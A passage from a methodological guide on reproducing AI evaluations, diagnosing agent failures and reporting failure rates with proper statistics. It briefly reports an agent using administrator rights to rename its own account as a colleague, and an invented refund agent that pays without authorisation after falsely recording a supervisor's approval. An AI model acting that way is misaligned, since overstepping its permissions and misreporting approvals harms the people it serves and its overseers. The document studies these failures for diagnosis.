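The cybersecurity strand came closer to a real test of reproducibility, because the UK institute, the Australian institute and the EU's AI Office all ran the agents. They tested two open models, E and F, on two public sets of security puzzles, Intercode (79 tasks) and Cybench (40). They began with a common baseline of ten attempts per task, at most 2.5 million tokens per attempt and a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is. Each institute then varied different settings. The published results are broken down by model and setting but not by institute, so readers can't use them to calculate how closely the three institutes agreed.

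Higher temperatures clearly lowered Model E's success rate but had little effect on Model F's, probably because Model F had two further limits that stopped it from choosing very unlikely words, and Model E did not. Two laboratories could therefore both report a temperature of 1 but have tested a model under quite different conditions. The report's list of key findings swaps the two models and attributes the decline to Model F, and UK AISI's summary repeats the mistake. Readers can catch it only because the report also includes the detailed results.

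Model E reached the token limit in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench. To test whether the limit was causing these failures, the institutes doubled it to 5 million tokens. Model E solved hardly any more tasks, because it had been using its tokens unproductively. The institutes recommend trying several limits on a comparable model before the main test and choosing one above the point where more tokens stop helping.

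Chance strongly affected results on individual tasks. Model E succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 49% of the Intercode tasks, as did Model F on 57%. With one attempt per task, two laboratories would get different results on many tasks even if their set-ups were identical. Running ten attempts instead of five made the overall success rate only slightly more certain.

The environment caused failures too. In one task, the agents couldn't download a file that opened normally in a web browser, probably because of restrictions in the test environment. A laboratory with different network rules might have got a different result. In another task, the prompt gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The agents could still have solved these tasks by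 another route, so the environment wasn't solely to blame for every failure, but these problems probably made the models look weaker than they are.

### What a protocol must fix and record

In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), the Network (NAAIMES) tells evaluators to keep complete transcripts of the tested model and the judge, and to record the exact version of everything that could affect the result. The table combines these instructions with what the joint exercise on agents adds about translation and human judging.

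| Fix and record | How results can differ otherwise |
|---|---|
| Model version and the company running it | Companies may run the same model with different context lengths or numerical precision |
| Version of the test and of its code | Two laboratories may use different items under the same name |
| Prompts, tools, network access and limits | An agent may fail because a file is out of reach |
| All sampling settings and the reasoning effort | The same temperature can have different effects |
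| Whether the model's safeguards are on | Refusals may look like inability |
| Number of attempts and how to combine them | One success in ten attempts counts as a pass under one rule and as 10% under another |
| Translations, including which parts of a tool stay in English | Names in the task may not match names in the tool |
| Judge model, its prompt and the guide for human annotators | One judge may pass what another fails |

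Even with all this fixed, a model's answers can differ from run to run. NAAIMES warns that this can happen even at a temperature of zero, for instance because of how the provider groups requests. It also recommends a small trial run before the full test and a comparison with published scores, since a large difference may mean the model is badly configured. But a laboratory that looks for errors only when its score differs greatly from the published one will miss errors that bring the two scores closer.

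Laboratories can also get different results when they adjust prompts to get the best performance from a model. NAAIMES asks evaluators who do this to record every change and to keep the items they use for tuning separate from those they report. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final result. For the 156 agent tasks, that would leave only 31 to 47 for the final result. According to a footnote in the guidance, the number of items matters more than the percentage. For a reproducibility test, the laboratories should agree on one set of prompts beforehand. If each tunes its own, a difference between their results may only show that one team was better at writing prompts.

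NAAIMES leaves agents out of its scope and directs readers to other documents, including NIST's AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. NAAIMES also bases its three principles for designing a protocol on AI 800-2: results should be comparable, the test should resemble real use, and the cost should be reasonable. These principles can conflict. For example, letting each institute adapt tasks to local payment services makes a test more realistic but its results less comparable.

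AI 800-2 was probably still a draft in late 2026. The Network's guidance still linked to the initial version in July, after the comment period had ended. NIST's November request for comments, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), concerns a different draft. A laboratory that follows AI 800-2 should therefore record which version it used.

This guidance can't replace having another laboratory repeat the test. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each joint exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote tasks and judged transcripts, but there is no record of it running a model, so its participation doesn't show whether it could have repeated the test independently.

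The airline and two partner laboratories could find the source of a disagreement by comparing their results in stages. They would start by judging the same set of transcripts, so any difference must come from the judging. Each would then run the same frozen model in a shared harness, with one agreed judge, to reveal differences in the computers and settings. Finally, each would run that model in its own harness with the agreed judge. If their results agree until this last stage, the harnesses are the likely cause, and the laboratories can swap harness components one at a time to find the one responsible. They should then repeat the last stage with Model B, because the harnesses may affect it differently.

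## Working out why a run failed

A failure rate doesn't show what went wrong in a particular run, even if several laboratories reproduce it. To find that out, someone has to read the transcript, the full record of messages, tool calls and results. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a transcript from an agent in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored, then copy the code and start a server. It had administrator rights in the company chat and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

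An analyst could describe this as a misdirected message, an unauthorised action or a failure to stop waiting, and each description suggests a different repair. A fixed order of work makes it easier for others to check the choice:

1. Preserve the transcript, the exact versions of the model and harness, and the environment (files, accounts, databases) as it stood at each step.
2. Rule out a test fault, such as a broken tool, an impossible task or a scorer that misread the answer.
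3. Mark the first consequential error, the earliest mistake whose effects reach the final failure. Mistakes that the agent later repaired don't count.
4. Assign a failure mode from an agreed list.
5. Propose a cause, and write down what it predicts that rival causes don't.
6. Replay the run several times from just before the marked step, with and without a correction.

### Making a failure happen again

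*AIFaultBench* (Shah, Rahman and Khomh, 2026) illustrates what an analyst has to preserve. The researchers collected 770 bug reports from 105 public software projects, ranging from machine-learning libraries to agents. For each fault, they recorded the affected version of the code, the other software it needs, scripts that set up the environment, and a script that triggers the failure. They spent up to three hours on each fault and reproduced 652 (84.7%).

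A fault counted as reproduced only if it appeared in all three runs under the same recorded conditions. For a crash, the error message had to match the reported one exactly. For a silent fault, where the program finishes but gives a wrong number, that number had to be within 5% of the reported one. Without this rule, an investigator could trigger a different failure and mistake it for the original.

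Of the other 118 faults, 46 needed hardware, data, passwords or other things that the researchers couldn't get. The remaining 72 didn't show the reported behaviour on the recorded version, or were affected by randomness or by changes in other software. The success rate would probably be lower for ordinary bug reports, because Shah and colleagues kept only reports with fairly complete information.

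The three-out-of-three rule suits faults in code better than mistakes by an agent. An agent that fails 90% of the time has a 73% chance (0.9³) of failing all three runs, and one that fails 40% of the time has only a 6% chance. For an agent, it makes more sense to record how often the failure recurs in, say, 20 runs.

### Failures that no agent caused

Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents with different roles work on one task. Eighty-eight of the runs came from Who&When, a public collection of 184 failed runs. For each run in the collection, human experts have marked the agent responsible for the failure and the step where it made the decisive mistake.

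In the collection's 58 "hand-crafted" runs, an orchestrator agent directs four others, including one that browses the web. Wang and colleagues noticed that in many of these runs, the model provider's content filter blocked a request from the orchestrator, the orchestrator crashed, and the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. A simple text search found the crash in 26 of the 58 runs, and 25 of those ended with such an answer. In 21 of the 25, human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator.

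Those labels may still point to real mistakes, since the web-browsing agent could have gone wrong long before the crash. But correcting its mistake might not have saved the run, because the filter could have blocked the orchestrator anyway. An analyst should therefore search for error codes, time limits and cut-off output, and check for a faulty task or answer key, before reading the agents' reasoning.

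### Finding the first consequential error

Who&When defines the decisive step of a failed run as the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. The experts judged which step this was from the transcripts, without rerunning anything.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven automatic methods for finding the agent and step responsible for a failure, including the paper's own, EMFA. The table shows how often four of them matched the human labels, in percent. The 126 "generated" runs are much shorter than the hand-crafted ones, so guessing works better on them.

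| Method | Agent, hand-crafted | Step, hand-crafted | Agent, generated | Step, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| A model reads the whole transcript | 48.3 | 5.2 | 59.5 | 15.9 |
| CHIEF | 72.4 | 29.3 | 68.8 | 45.6 |
| EMFA | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |

A model that only reads the transcript names the right agent about half the time, but on the generated runs it finds the right step less often than random guessing would. *AgenTracer* also reports accuracy generally below 10% for leading reasoning models.

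EMFA uses a language model to identify which earlier steps each step took information from. It then traces the final failure back through these links and looks for loops in which the agents repeat themselves without progress. This gives at most four candidate steps. The language model then judges which of them, if corrected, would have made the run succeed.

EMFA has the highest step accuracy of the eleven, but its lead over CHIEF on the hand-crafted runs is two runs out of 58. That lead also depends on the underlying model, GPT-4o. When Liao and colleagues used three newer open models instead, EMFA found the step in 25% to 29% of the hand-crafted runs and about 40% of the generated ones, which is no better than CHIEF's published results. At these rates, an analyst could use such a tool to decide where to start reading, but would still have to find the step themselves.

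The human labels are also imperfect. Wang and colleagues looked for where each error first entered the run. They placed it at the labelled step in 40 of the 88 Who&When runs, earlier in 37 and later in 11. In the earlier cases, the plan usually contained a wrong assumption that the labelled step then acted on. Both answers can be reasonable. For the office agent, Wang and colleagues chose the decision to rename the account. Another analyst might choose the message to the wrong colleague, since the agent could still have written to the real Alex Turner after the renaming. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows for this by combining the judgements of several annotators and accepting more than one step.

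Some runs may have no decisive step. Wang and colleagues found a second, independent fault in 34 of their 95 runs. If either fault alone was enough to make the run fail, correcting just one would not prevent the failure, so neither step meets the definition.

Another approach is to create failures with a known origin. *Who&When Pro* replays successful runs up to a chosen step and then inserts an error. It keeps only the runs that fail as a result, according to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the data to train a method for locating errors. The resulting 12,326 runs have much more reliable labels than expert judgement can provide. But inserted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones agents make themselves. Runs with one inserted error are also poor preparation for diagnosing failures with two causes.

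### How MAST was built

Once analysts have marked an error, they need a shared list of failure modes to classify it. The best-known list for multi-agent systems is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Cemri, Pan and colleagues developed it from 150 transcripts for their 2025 paper, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* The annotators started without categories, described each failure in their own words, and grouped similar descriptions. Several annotators then labelled the same runs separately and discussed their disagreements. They rewrote, merged or split the definitions that had caused the disagreements, then labelled again.

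This produced 14 failure modes in three groups. Cemri and colleagues attributed about 44% of the failures they counted to system design issues, 32% to misalignment between agents, and 24% to poor checking of the result. The most common modes were repeating steps (16%), acting against one's stated reasoning (13%), not recognising when to stop (12%) and disobeying the task description (12%).

Wang and colleagues labelled their own 95 runs with MAST's failure modes, averaging 2.9 modes per run. Incorrect verification, in which an agent checks the work and wrongly approves it, made up about 16% of their labels, compared with 9% in MAST's own count. The difference could come from the systems, the tasks or the annotators, so neither figure shows how common the mode is in general.

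A list of failure modes built from transcripts also reflects the kind of system that produced the transcripts. MAST's transcripts came from agents that shared a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that work for different people and keep private information. It found that three of MAST's modes, including step repetition, don't arise in that setting, but that some modes missing from MAST do. Annotators who use an existing list therefore need an "other" category, and should review the failures they put there.

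### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

If two annotators often give the same failure different labels, such as "tool misuse" and "other", a count of failure modes depends on who did the labelling.

| | Second annotator: tool misuse | Second annotator: other |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: tool misuse | 40 | 10 |
| First annotator: other | 10 | 40 |

They agree on 80 of the 100 failures. But each uses each label half the time, so two people who labelled at random in those proportions would agree on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% of them. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the annotators achieved:

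κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

The annotators' agreement was 30 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 50. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

The correction matters most when one label is rare. Suppose the annotators had agreed on "other" 80 times and disagreed on the remaining 20, split evenly as before. They would still agree 80% of the time, despite never identifying the same case of tool misuse. But each would now use "other" 90% of the time, so chance agreement would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, and kappa would be about −0.11.

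MAST's annotators reached a kappa of 0.88 after revising the definitions together, so newcomers who have only the written definitions may well agree less. High agreement also doesn't make labels correct, since two annotators can share a misreading. Agreement is still worth measuring before anyone counts failures, and the examples that annotators disagree on show which definitions need work.

### Language models as annotators

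Reading thousands of transcripts takes people too long, so researchers often use language models to label them. Cemri and colleagues compared a model's labels with those of human experts, first with only the definitions of the failure modes in the prompt and then with labelled examples as well. Without examples, the model correctly judged whether a given failure mode was present in a run 89% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.58. With examples, accuracy rose to 94% and kappa to 0.77.

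With examples, the model had a recall of 0.77 and a precision of 0.83, so it missed 23% of the failures that people had marked, and 17% of the failures it reported were false alarms. Given these figures and the model's accuracy, a failure mode must have been present in only about 16% of the decisions. An annotator that never reported a failure would therefore have been about 84% accurate, with a kappa of 0. For a diagnosis, recall and precision for each failure mode are much more useful than overall accuracy. A model might find nearly every repeated step but miss most fabricated facts.

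Software for running and recording tests, such as Inspect AI from the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs, is widely available. *Project KALEIDOSCOPE* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) adds a check on the language models that judge the answers. Its software sets up three judges for each criterion and compares their verdicts with human labels on a sample of answers. It then takes a majority vote among the judges whose macro F1 (a score combining precision and recall, averaged over the possible labels) is above 0.5. If no judge passes, the software gives no automatic score and flags the need for human review.

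The principle is sound, but 0.5 is a low threshold. With two equally common labels, a judge that guessed at random would score about 0.5 and could easily pass by luck. In a trial with four teams, each testing its own application, people reviewed only about 40 answers in total, roughly ten per application, which is far too few to tell a good judge from a mediocre one. Tan and colleagues present the threshold as a local check that teams should adjust to the risk. They also found that a judge did substantially worse when asked to score several criteria in one prompt, so an analyst should ask about one failure mode at a time.

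Wang and colleagues relied entirely on a language model, Claude, to annotate their 95 runs, and haven't yet measured its agreement with people. But their protocol requires the annotator to cite the exact step for each claim about where something happened, so a reader can look it up. The text search that found the content-filter crashes required no judgement, and such a search is preferable for any failure that always leaves the same text in the log.

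### Why a label is not a cause

Even a correct label may leave the cause open. Wang and colleagues assigned the label "incorrect verification" to 44 runs and traced them to five kinds of origin:

| Where the error began | Runs |
|---|---|
| A wrong decision despite adequate information | 16 |
| An invented fact or result | 16 |
| A garbled handover between agents | 6 |
| A misread observation | 4 |
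| A defective task description | 2 |

An agent approved wrong work in all 44 runs, but telling it to "check more carefully" would not help much if it had received the wrong task. The labelled failure may also not have affected the outcome. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) reports that the MAST team found verification failures are also frequent in successful runs.

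The transcript can still narrow down the possible causes. In 68 of the 95 runs, Wang and colleagues found that evidence contradicting the agents' mistake was available before the final failure. Agents acted on it in only 7 of those runs. In 41, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on regardless. Giving the agent the same evidence again may not help in such cases. The transcript doesn't show whether a clearer warning would have changed what the agent did, so finding that out requires a replay.

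### A replay test

Suppose the airline's refund agent pays a customer $640 without asking a supervisor. At step 12, the agent had written a summary that wrongly said a supervisor had approved the refund. The airline restores the run to just after that step and continues it 20 times with the original summary and 20 times with the false statement replaced by "approval not yet requested". In these invented results, the agent asks a supervisor before paying in 2 of the 20 original continuations and 15 of the 20 corrected ones.

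The success rate rises from 10% to 75%. The 95% interval for the increase runs from about 35 to 81 percentage points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The result supports the claim that changing the summary made the agent much more likely to ask in this run, with this model and these settings. The 20 original continuations are essential because if the agent had asked in 14 of them, the failure in the first run would have been largely bad luck.

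The new sentence mentions approval, so it may have worked as a reminder rather than by removing a false belief. The airline could test this by deleting the false statement without adding anything. It could also change an unrelated sentence at the same step, to check whether editing the summary helps by itself. REFLECT, one of the replay methods that Pakhomov and Nijkamp review, includes two such controls, one with a dummy correction and one with a correction at the wrong step.

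Five corrected continuations still failed. Another fault may have caused those failures, or the agent may be unreliable at this point. The test also doesn't explain why the agent wrote the false summary. It may, for instance, have confused a customer's claim with a supervisor's decision. The airline could test this by replaying the run from before step 12 without that claim. Since all 40 continuations start from a single run, they don't show how many of the airline's unauthorised refunds begin with a false summary. To estimate that, the airline would have to repeat the test on a sample of other failed runs.

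*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a method in which the analyst has the same model produce the suspected step again many times and measures how the outcomes change. This tests steps the model itself produces, rather than a correction written by the analyst. If the agent usually writes a correct summary and then asks a supervisor, the false summary was a chance error that affected the outcome. If it writes the same false summary every time, the method can't show the effect of a true one, and the analyst needs to write a correction. So far, the method has been validated only on artificial examples with known causes.

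Few analyses of agent failures replay a run by restoring the working environment and having the same agent continue from there. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failures. One model counted one paper that included such a replay, and the other counted three. The models disagreed much more about how many papers make any change to an agent's history or surroundings partway through a run, with counts of 22 and 13, because one applied a stricter definition.

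### Restoring the same state

A replay is useful only if the restored run matches the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this by saving 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. They continued each one with a fixed program instead of a language model, so any difference had to come from the environment. They restored each state five times, using the same random seed. The five copies of each state behaved identically, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

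The saved state left out the current position in the computer's sequence of random numbers, so each copy restarted the sequence while the original run was already partway through it. Once the researchers also saved the position, all 24 restored states matched the original run. Comparing the copies only with one another would never have revealed the problem, so an analyst has to compare them with the original run, or with one rebuilt by repeating all its steps.

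The final scores were the same in every condition because the fixed program retried failed tools until they worked. A language model might respond differently to an unexpected tool failure, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't measure this. For the airline's comparison of 2 and 15 successes, both sets of continuations have to start from the same state, and the unedited ones should fail about as often as the live agent would from that point. Neither set has to match the original step by step.

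The office agent's failure is harder to analyze because its mistake changed the environment as well as the transcript. If an analyst removed the renaming from the transcript but left the account renamed, the agent would find a second "Alex Turner" in the chat with no record of how it got there. Any new failure might come from that mismatch. To measure the full effect of the renaming, the analyst has to restore both the conversation and the chat accounts to their state before it happened, then have the agent look up the real Alex Turner instead.

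## Reporting a failure profile and its uncertainty

After diagnosing the failed runs, analysts need to publish the results in a form others can use. A failure profile does this by listing failure rates by condition and failure mode, each with its uncertainty. The invented profile below is for the airline's Model B, which answered every question five times. All three bereavement rows use the same 50 questions.

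| Condition | Failure mode | Questions | Failure rate | 95% interval | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bereavement, exception at the end of the policy | Promises an excluded discount | 50 | 80% | 70–90% | High |
| Bereavement, exception at the top | Promises an excluded discount | 50 | 20% | 10–30% | High |
| Bereavement, exception at the end | Gives the wrong deadline for a claim | 50 | 10% | 3–17% | Low |
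| Refunds | Promises an excluded refund | 50 | 0% | 0–6% | High |
| Any subject, in French | Not tested | 0 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The airline should also give the exact versions of the model, the harness and the judge, including the judge's prompt. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compares 12 prompts for one judge model. Changing the prompt moved the measured rate of harmful answers on copyright items by 39.6 percentage points, even though the answers were the same. The safest and least safe of the six models kept their ranks, but some in the middle swapped places.

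### Accuracy on the test and beyond it

The 80% in the first row could describe how often Model B fails these 50 questions, or how often it would fail similar ones. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which NIST published in February as AI 800-3, call the first kind of measurement benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. (A failure rate is one minus the accuracy.)

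Benchmark accuracy is uncertain only because a model's answers vary from run to run. Generalized accuracy has a wider interval because it also includes the uncertainty from the choice of questions, since a different 50 might have been easier or harder. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

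The benchmark figure is enough for an engineer checking whether a harness update changed anything, but an airline that wants to know how Model B will perform with new customers needs the generalized figure. That figure applies only to questions like those in the test. If the airline had built the test from the 50 hardest complaints on file, no formula could turn the result into a failure rate for ordinary customers.

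### Why repeated runs are not new items

Five runs per question give the airline 250 results but still only 50 questions. If Model B misses an exception once, it will probably miss it again. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 99 programming problems, running each problem five times with each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems.

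They split the variance of an average score into two parts:

Variance = (*b* + *w*/*R*) / *N*

Here *N* is the number of questions, *R* the number of runs per question, *b* the variance between questions and *w* the variance between runs of the same question. More runs per question reduce only the second part.

For Model B's 80%, a single result has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Suppose three-quarters of this, or 0.12, comes from differences between questions, a share close to the median in Zhou and colleagues' study. The variance for new questions is then (0.12 + 0.04/5)/50 = 0.00256, which gives a 95% margin of about 10 points either way. For these 50 questions alone, only the variation between runs counts, so the margin is about 2.5 points. Treating all 250 results as independent gives a margin of 5 points, which is half the correct size for new questions and double the correct size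 for these 50.

Zhou and colleagues found errors of about the same size in both directions. With correct intervals for new problems, they could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in their ranking. Unlimited runs would have narrowed the median model's interval by only 14% compared with a single run. They used a fairly low temperature, so repeated runs may help more when answers are more random. Two or three runs per question are still worthwhile, because a tester can't use a single run to estimate *b* and *w* separately.

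Repeated ratings from the same judge have a similar problem. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of one item by the same language model gave only as much information as one to two independent ratings. Questions from the same source can also be related. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) examines benchmarks whose items come from a few sources, often between two and ten. If the airline wrote ten questions from each of five policies, it might have to treat its sample size as five policies rather than 50 questions when it estimates how Model B would handle a new policy.

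### A mixed model for the airline's test

AI 800-3 recommends considering a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical model that estimates the effects of several factors at once while allowing for differences between items. For a test of two systems under two conditions, it could be:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = baseline + system + condition + system × condition + item

The left side is the log-odds of a failure, where *p* is its probability. Failure rates of 20%, 50% and 80% have log-odds of −1.39, 0 and +1.39. Suppose that on an average question Model A fails 20% of the time wherever the exception appears, while Model B fails 20% of the time when the exception is at the top and 80% when it is at the end.

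| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Log-odds that Model A fails an average question with the exception at the top | −1.39 |
| System | Change from switching to Model B while the exception stays at the top | 0 |
| Condition | Change from moving the exception to the end for Model A | 0 |
| System × condition | Extra change for Model B when the exception is at the end | 2.77 |
| Item | How much harder or easier a question is than average | Different for each question |

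The problem lies entirely in the interaction between the model and the position of the exception. Model B does worse than Model A only when the exception is at the end, a position Model A handles. A question one unit harder than average would raise a 20% failure rate to 40%, and an 80% rate to 92%.

The model is "mixed" because it estimates a separate value for each system and condition but treats the questions as a sample from a larger population, estimating how widely their difficulty varies. The systems and conditions get their own values because the airline cares about those particular ones. All runs of one question share the same item term, so the model doesn't count five runs as five separate questions.

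The failure rate on a question of average difficulty usually differs from the average failure rate over all questions. If difficulty has a standard deviation of 2 on the log-odds scale, an 80% rate on such a question corresponds to about 70% over the population. An analyst has to average over the range of difficulty before reporting generalized accuracy.

Keller and colleagues tried this approach on 22 commercial models and three benchmarks. It gave narrower intervals than simple averages but required more assumptions, such as the spread of question difficulty. The results can also help diagnose failures. NIST describes two sets of reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than others. On tasks about logical fallacies, they were less consistent from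 run to run. An investigator would start with the hard questions for the table problems and with repeated runs of the same question for the fallacy tasks.

A test of agents also needs terms for the harness. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed nine agent benchmarks and estimated how much of the variance in average scores reflected lasting differences between the things being ranked. The share was at least 93% on every benchmark for complete systems, meaning a model with a particular harness, but ranged from 15% to 84% for models alone. The 15% was on a web-browsing benchmark, where an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised the share only to about 15.3%, because the rankings depended on which harness ran each model.

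They also estimate an 84% probability that success on individual tasks varied more with the harness than with the model. A harness can thus change which tasks an agent fails without changing its total score much, so reporting the harness may matter even more for a failure profile than for a total score.

### Conditions with no failures

Model B promised no excluded refunds on the 50 refund questions. To find the highest failure rate still compatible with that result, a tester asks which rate would give 50 passes in a row only 5% of the time. If the trials are independent and the failure rate is *p*, the probability of 50 passes is (1 − *p*)^50. Setting this to 0.05 gives:

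*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 0.058

The upper limit is about 6% at 95% confidence. Medical researchers approximate this limit with the rule of three, which gives 3/*n* after *n* trials without an event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples larger than 30, and also asks how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. That question matters here because a judge that never detects a wrong promise would report zero failures for any model.

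The limit is much higher if the trials are not independent. Fifty runs without a failure might give little more information than ten independent trials if they cover only ten questions, and the limit for ten trials is 26%. The limit is also higher for a small subgroup. If only ten of the 50 questions were about cancelled flights, the airline could rule out a failure rate above 26% on those questions, but it could not rule out a rate of 10%.

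For rare failures, a clean result is weak evidence unless the test is very large. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 299 clean trials. After 520 clean trials, the odds that the true rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% fall by less than a quarter.

Testing may also have missed whole failure modes. Dividing the number of modes seen exactly once by the number of runs gives a simple estimate of the chance that the next run will show a new one. If six modes appeared once each in 200 runs, the estimate is 3%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper limit on this chance that stays valid however often testers check it, so they can stop testing when it is low enough. Such a limit applies only to further runs of the kind already tested, so one calculated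 from the airline's English questions doesn't apply to French ones.

### Many comparisons at once

A detailed profile allows many comparisons, and some may show a difference by chance. Suppose the airline makes a change that has no effect on failure rates, then compares the rates before and after it in 20 conditions, testing each difference at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If the conditions share questions, false alarms tend to occur together, so the chance of at least one is usually lower, but the average number is still one.

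The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each needs a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing had changed) of 0.0025 or less. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, but it also misses more real failures. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences it reports. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.0025, the second with 0.005, the third with 0.0075 and so on. It reports every difference up to the last one that passes.

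Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. One difference is significant under Bonferroni and three are under Benjamini–Hochberg. For a diagnosis, Benjamini–Hochberg is often the better choice, because the airline can retest all three conditions with new questions and discard any false alarms.

*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to its main tests and labels the others exploratory. The airline can do the same if it chooses its main tests before seeing the results. It should also publish how many comparisons it made, including those with null results.

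### Four thousand models on one leaderboard

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, applied related methods to more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that combines six benchmarks. They first tested whether the items provide independent evidence, using six explanations of why models succeed on the same items, such as one general ability, a separate ability for each benchmark, or both. Under all six, some items remained linked in ways the proposed abilities could not explain. Two linked items give less information than two independent ones, so an interval that ignores the link will usually be too narrow.

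The models were not independent either. Many were altered or merged copies of a few base models, so a pattern that appears in 500 entries may come from a handful of original models.

They then divided the variance in scores by source. Differences between benchmarks accounted for 43%, mostly because some are harder than others. This part can't change the ranking when every model is tested on every benchmark. The contributor who submitted the model accounted for about 9%, compared with 4% for the model's architecture and 2% for its type of tuning. Contributors differ in training data, computing power and documentation, among other things, so the 9% doesn't identify a cause. Researchers comparing architectures should still check whether differences between contributors explain their results.

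Hardy and colleagues also ranked the models by estimated general ability, with these influences removed. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. The top places therefore depend heavily on how the models are scored, though this doesn't prove that the new order is right. General ability is a different quantity from the leaderboard's average, and its estimate depends on the chosen statistical model. The leaderboard's entries also don't represent language models as a whole.

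### The demand for one number

Testers have good reason to publish a total score, but they should publish its weights and the full profile beside it. Many users will say they can't act on a table with dozens of rows, since an airline has to buy one model and a regulator may need one threshold. If the testers publish no total, someone else will average the rows, probably with equal weights. Readers still need the full profile because two very different profiles can both add up to 160 correct answers out of 200.

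*SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding security benchmark that weights medium, high and critical cases 1, 2 and 4, and also weights the scenarios. It reports both weighted and unweighted totals, separate scores for each scenario and programming language, and the result of every test case.

The choice of severity weights can change which model ranks higher. Suppose that in 100 conversations System X makes 24 mild errors and 2 severe ones, and System Y makes 8 mild and 6 severe. The table gives each system's weighted error total, where lower is better.

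| Weight of a severe error (mild = 1) | System X | System Y | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | 20 | Y |
| 4 | 32 | 32 | Tie |
| 8 | 40 | 56 | X |

The break-even weight, 4, is worth publishing because a buyer may find it easier to decide whether a severe error is more than four times as bad as a mild one than to choose an exact weight. A high weight also magnifies the effect of chance. The difference between 2 and 6 severe errors in 100 conversations could easily be luck, so System X's lead at a weight of 8 is less certain than it looks. The weighted total needs its own uncertainty interval, and the testers should run more conversations of the kind that produce severe errors.

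Reversals happen in real results too. *StoreBench* (2026), a test of agents that run online shops, combines scores for business results, reliability and continuity. Gemini 3.8 Flash leads GPT-5.6 Sol 0.552 to 0.538 with the standard weights, but trails it 0.608 to 0.619 when reliability gets more weight. The top four models keep their order under both sets of weights.

*First, do NOHARM* (2025), a medical benchmark, weights mild, moderate and severe harms 1:8:24. Its developers chose these weights by searching for values that kept the ranking stable. A stable ranking is not evidence that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. Doctors and patients are better placed to judge that, preferably before anyone knows which model the weights will favour.

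Weighting the results can't make up for a condition that nobody tested. Suppose a tenth of the airline's customers write in French, but nobody tested Model B in French. If it fails 10% of the English conversations, its overall failure rate could be anywhere from 9% to 19%. The airline should print that range next to the total.

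## Finding and repairing faults in the benchmark itself

Model B's 80% failure rate on bereavement questions depends on 50 answer keys that somebody at the airline wrote. If the airline has since changed its policy and nobody updated the keys, some of the 40 failures are correct answers. A wrong key can also count a real failure as a pass.

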